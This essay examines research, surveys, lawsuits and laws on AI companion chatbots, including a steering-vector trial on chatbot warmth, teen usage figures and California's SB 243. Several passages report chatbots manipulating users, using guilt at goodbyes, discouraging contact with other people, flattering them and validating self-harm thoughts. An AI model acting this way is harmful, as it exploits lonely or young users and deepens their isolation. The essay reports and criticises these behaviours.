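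The best test of this is an experiment in which people don't choose their chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 UK adults at random to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship through jokes, apparent feelings and personal disclosures. By adding or subtracting that pattern, they could make the model warmer or colder to varying degrees. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about British politics.

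The warmer versions produced more attachment. On a 100-point scale, people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm model, and very warm ones put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the peak.

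This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment in people who didn't seek it, though a six-point effect is far from a commitment like marriage. The researchers also looked for a pattern they regarded as a sign of dependency, in which people want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Albrecht is right that it could happen to people who use chatbots normally, but it probably won't happen to any given user.

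The word "trick" is harder to defend because it implies that people are mistaken about what they are talking to. Only 1.3% of the Reddit posts treated the chatbot as fully human. One member wrote that regularly discussing the code and probabilities behind a companion called Wren had made the feelings stronger. Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband, told Axios that people who choose AI companionship are lonely, but that most know what they are getting into.

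Chatbots can nudge people toward a belief or a relationship without tricking them outright. After a month with the warmer versions, participants in Kirk's trial scored about 5 points higher on a scale measuring belief that AI is conscious, although most still thought it wasn't. Several people interviewed by Lee and colleagues said that their chatbot companion had suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", and they took this as the start of the relationship.

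### Karny: loneliness or manipulation

Sheer Karny, another of the preprint's authors, told Williams that many of these users are already struggling, so the choice may be between leaving them lonely and leaving them with a system that could manipulate them.

Manipulation is a real danger, but the evidence for it is strongest in companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six such apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that users would miss something. These tactics made people stay longer. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults with current or former AI partners, concluded that the apps' features combine to "manufacture intimacy".

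Most of the Reddit members who named a product used ChatGPT, which the audit didn't cover. In the Elon survey, where 83% of respondents had used ChatGPT, 27% said their chatbot sometimes seemed to want to keep them talking, and 6% said it discouraged them from talking to other people. These are users' impressions, but they suggest the problem isn't confined to companion apps.

The other half of Karny's dilemma depends on the chatbot relieving loneliness. About 184 of the Reddit posts said it did. In Kirk's trial, however, a month with a warm chatbot left people no less lonely than a month with a cold one, and conversations about personal matters left them in slightly worse emotional health than conversations about politics. The participants were ordinary adults, not isolated ones, so someone with no one else to talk to might benefit more. For most people, the evidence that chatbots relieve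 loneliness is weaker than the dilemma implies.

Many users don't face that choice. Five of Lee's 13 interviewees had human partners, and some Reddit members say they have families, hobbies and plenty of friends. Among the few posts that described an effect on human relationships, about 47 reported improvement and 30 reported damage.

A chatbot that keeps some distance might also offer lonely people a way out of the dilemma, giving them most of what they value with less risk of dependence. Participants in Kirk's trial at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation, partly because people had grown to like the cold ones. They rated both as equally helpful throughout. But the participants had to use the version they were given, while a lonely person at home can switch to a warmer one.

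## Young users, lawsuits and what companies owe

In her 12 January 2026 entry on AI companions for MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), Williams writes that chatbots can give some people much-needed support and can make underlying problems worse in others. The subheading describes relationships with chatbots as safe for some people and dangerous for others.

The newsroom chooses the technologies it expects to bring the biggest changes, "for better or worse", so inclusion on the list is not an endorsement. Mat Honan, the editor in chief, points out that the 2023 list included cheap military drones. AI companions are on the list because so many people now use them. Amy Nordrum, an executive editor who helps compile it, said in NPR's *Will these tech trends take off in 2026?* (2026) that close relationships with chatbots had "almost become mainstream" in the past year.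 She thought they could be fun or helpful for someone who is lonely or wants to vent, but that they might also create dependence or distance from real people.

In its press release, MIT Technology Review (2026) says every technology on the list has the potential to solve urgent global problems and "create immense progress", but Williams makes no similar claim about AI companions.

### What 72% of teenagers did

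Williams writes that 72% of US teenagers have used AI for companionship. The figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. The report draws on a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. When asked "How often do you interact with AI companions?", 28% said they never had.

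The teenagers first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters" that they could text or talk with at any time. It covered Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions, but excluded homework helpers. The examples ranged from talking through feelings to role-playing with a character from a favourite game. A teenager who role-played with a character once, for ten minutes, therefore counts towards the 72%.

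| What teenagers reported | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| Had ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Used one daily | 13% |
| Used one for any social or relationship purpose | 33% |
| – conversation or social practice | 18% |
| – emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| – role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| – as a friend or best friend | 9% |
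| – romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |
| Used or saw one as a tool or program | 46% |

Respondents could choose several purposes. Williams's phrase "for companionship" fits the 33% much better than the 72%, though the 33% includes teenagers who were only practising conversation. Among those who had used companions, the most common reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%), and 80% spent more time with their friends than with AI companions.

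In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, its founder, James Steyer, describes a generation "replacing human connection with machines". The organisation's own figures don't support that. Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions and backs a legal ban for minors, so it has a reason to lead with the largest number.

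The smaller numbers are still concerning. A third of the teenagers who used companions had discussed something important or serious with one instead of a person. A later survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or about 32% of all children that age, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. A quarter of those who had done so sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Children who used AI more often also tended to be lonelier, but as in the adult studies, nobody knows which came first.

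### Where the lawsuits stand

According to Williams, families suing OpenAI and Character.AI allege that the chatbots' companion-like behaviour contributed to the suicides of two teenagers. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records on the website of the app maker Veisund.

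Megan Garcia's case got furthest. In October 2024 she sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging among other things that the app was a defective product. The defendants argued that the app was not legally a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

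A court can order a company to check ages without deciding what a chatbot may say. Conway's distinction is much harder to apply to warmth or flattery, because the alleged defect is the way the chatbot talks. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that companies that shape their chatbots' voices can't easily claim to be mere conduits for other people's content. That seems right for ChatGPT's default manner, which OpenAI chooses. It is less clear for a character that a user wrote, or for Ayrin's instructions to Leo.

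Garcia's case ended before any court decided the question. The parties announced a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, five days before the magazine released its list, and Garcia permanently dropped the case on 15 October. The court record doesn't include the terms. Moen found that another family's agreement was part of a "global settlement" with many claimants, so most of the family suits against Character.AI ended without a ruling on whether the app had caused harm.

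Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, using a procedure that lets a company sell itself under court supervision. Investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023, as Harrison Dupré (2026) noted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Disney plans to buy some of its assets for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026).

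The number of suits against OpenAI is still growing. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his suicide. Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

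Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states suing had coordinated, shared lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the suits are not the result of eight separate investigations. The states are suing under consumer-protection law, which generally covers whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. They may therefore win without proving what caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing for a family to prove. No court has ruled on these suits yet.

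### Which California law?

Williams ends her entry by predicting more regulation. She cites rules signed by California's governor in September 2025 that will make the biggest AI companies publicise what they are doing to keep users safe. The date and description match SB 53, which Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September. But SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, as shown by the title of the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

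California's law on companion chatbots is SB 243, which Newsom approved two weeks later. Williams's entry mentions lawsuits from November, so SB 243 was already law when she finished it and would have been a much better example. The table draws on the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) and the text of SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

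| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the most advanced models | Anyone offering Californians a chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | Disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled; maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm |
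| Extra duties to minors | None specific to companionship | Disclosure, break reminders and limits on sexual content |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties, through the attorney general | Injured people can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how the company markets it. It exempts chatbots that people use only for productivity and similar work. ChatGPT therefore probably counts as one, which is sensible given how many people with AI partners use it.

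The duties to minors are modest. A company that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to AI and, in a continuing conversation, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It doesn't have to remind a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night. The law also doesn't require companies to check ages, so a company that knows less about its users has fewer duties to them.

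The law also does little about attachment in adults. Most people with AI partners already know they aren't talking to a human, so a reminder is unlikely to change much. The crisis protocol is more useful, because it applies to every user and directs anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a helpline. From July 2027 companies must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, which will give researchers a figure they don't have now.

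### Safeguards at home and in China

Companies have added protections of their own. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit what ChatGPT tells their teenagers about subjects such as dieting, sexuality and risky activities. Williams mentions these controls and OpenAI's plan for a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

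Parental controls only help if parents use them, and many aren't involved. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Among children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot, only a third told a trusted adult.

Bans for minors have a different weakness, since children can lie about their age. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted that teenagers were using Claude as a companion even though Anthropic requires its users to be 18. Robb and Mann want companies to use checks that don't rely on a user's word. Those checks would require collecting more information about everyone, including adults who would rather not show identification to the company that hosts their AI partner.

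China adopted much broader rules in July 2026. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the rules aim to curb emotional dependence itself, in adults as well as children. They ban minors from relationships with AI and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental health crisis. OpenAI offers a similar alert, but only for users who turn it on.

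One of Beijing's main reasons for the rules is the falling birthrate. Officials worry that people who fall in love with chatbots won't marry and have children. This gives the government reason to discourage a chatbot relationship even if it makes the person happier, so other countries should be careful about copying the rules as a model of user protection. The ban for minors and the crisis alerts can be defended without reference to birthrates.

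### Do chatbots cause delusions?

Williams also writes that conversations with chatbots have been linked to "AI-induced delusions" and have led people to imagine they had unlocked hidden knowledge. "Induced" implies that the chatbot caused the delusion, which researchers have not established. In March 2026 a Stanford study of chat logs could not determine whether chatbots cause delusions or amplify existing ones.

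Chat logs alone are unlikely to settle this. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has found a pattern in prime numbers that the government wants to suppress, and over three weeks the chatbot agrees with him more and more warmly. He may have been well when he started, and a less agreeable listener would have talked him out of it. Or he may already have been falling ill, and would have found the same pattern in a newspaper. The transcript could look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know about his health before the first message and compare him with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

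The distinction matters a lot in court, where a family has to show that the product caused the harm, but much less to a company deciding how its chatbot should behave. Making an existing delusion stronger is reason enough to stop a chatbot from agreeing. In either case, the man is better off with a chatbot that gently questions his theory, although he would probably rate the agreeable version more highly.

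### What companies owe an isolated adult

Most of the views in Williams's stories on what companies owe come from people she interviewed. Henry Papadatos, managing director of the nonprofit SaferAI, told her that companies spend too little time on safety. Cheng's team proposed that developers warn users about social sycophancy and limit the use of their models in socially sensitive situations. Pataranutaporn wants systems that help people without drawing them in.

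Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, asked whether dependence on a chatbot is harmful in itself or whether only toxic relationships are. The other proposals depend on the answer. She also warned that a moral panic would stigmatise the people who use these systems.

OpenAI told Williams that it wanted ChatGPT to be useful rather than flattering and that it had withdrawn an update that made the chatbot too agreeable. It did not respond about the Reddit study. It is much harder for a company to say whether a customer's marriage to its chatbot is a fault than to recognize flattery as one and fix it.

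A man might live alone, see almost nobody and talk to a chatbot partner every evening. He might say it helps him, but also depend on it emotionally and become distressed whenever the service is down.

If dependence is a harm in itself, the company should make his chatbot partner less warm or limit his hours. If only toxic relationships are harmful, it should not intervene unless the chatbot does something like make him feel guilty for logging off or discourage him from meeting people. The trials can't settle this for him, because they mostly studied less isolated people. His own opinion is the best evidence available, though someone who depends on a chatbot may find it hard to judge whether it is good for them.

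A company that wants to take away a user's chatbot partner should have to prove that doing so is justified, because it would certainly cause the user distress and nobody has shown that it would help. That argument is weaker for a 14-year-old, who has less experience to judge by and would lose more if the chatbot replaced learning to get on with people.

A warning probably wouldn't harm this man, but Ayrin's case suggests it wouldn't help him much either. Limits on socially sensitive uses would be worse for him, because his whole relationship with the chatbot is a socially sensitive use. They would also do the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask, since others could turn to a sister or a therapist.

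Pataranutaporn's aim is easier to meet for new users than for existing ones. A newcomer could start with a less warm chatbot and grow to like it, as people did in Kirk's trial, but this man would lose a familiar partner. A company could give the less warm version only to new users, but it would then have to keep existing users on a model it considers unsafe.

Flattery is the exception, and the company should make that change even if it upsets him. Suppose he has fallen out with his brother, the one person likely to visit. Going by Cheng's experiment, a sycophantic partner would leave him less willing to make up. The advice that pleases him most could help keep him isolated, so helping him includes giving honest advice, whatever view one takes of dependence.

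China's emergency alerts would help him only if he had somebody to name. If the most likely choice is that same brother, a compulsory alert could reveal the relationship to the person he least wants to know about it, and he might stop telling the chatbot when he feels desperate. OpenAI's voluntary version avoids that risk but misses anyone who never turns it on. For adults, a voluntary contact plus a crisis line for everyone seems the better compromise.

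He also depends on the company staying in business. Character.AI's users now don't know what a buyer will do with the characters they talk to. A company could give people like him several months' notice before it changes or closes a service, and let them take their conversations with them. This wouldn't conflict with the other duties, but SB 243 doesn't require it.
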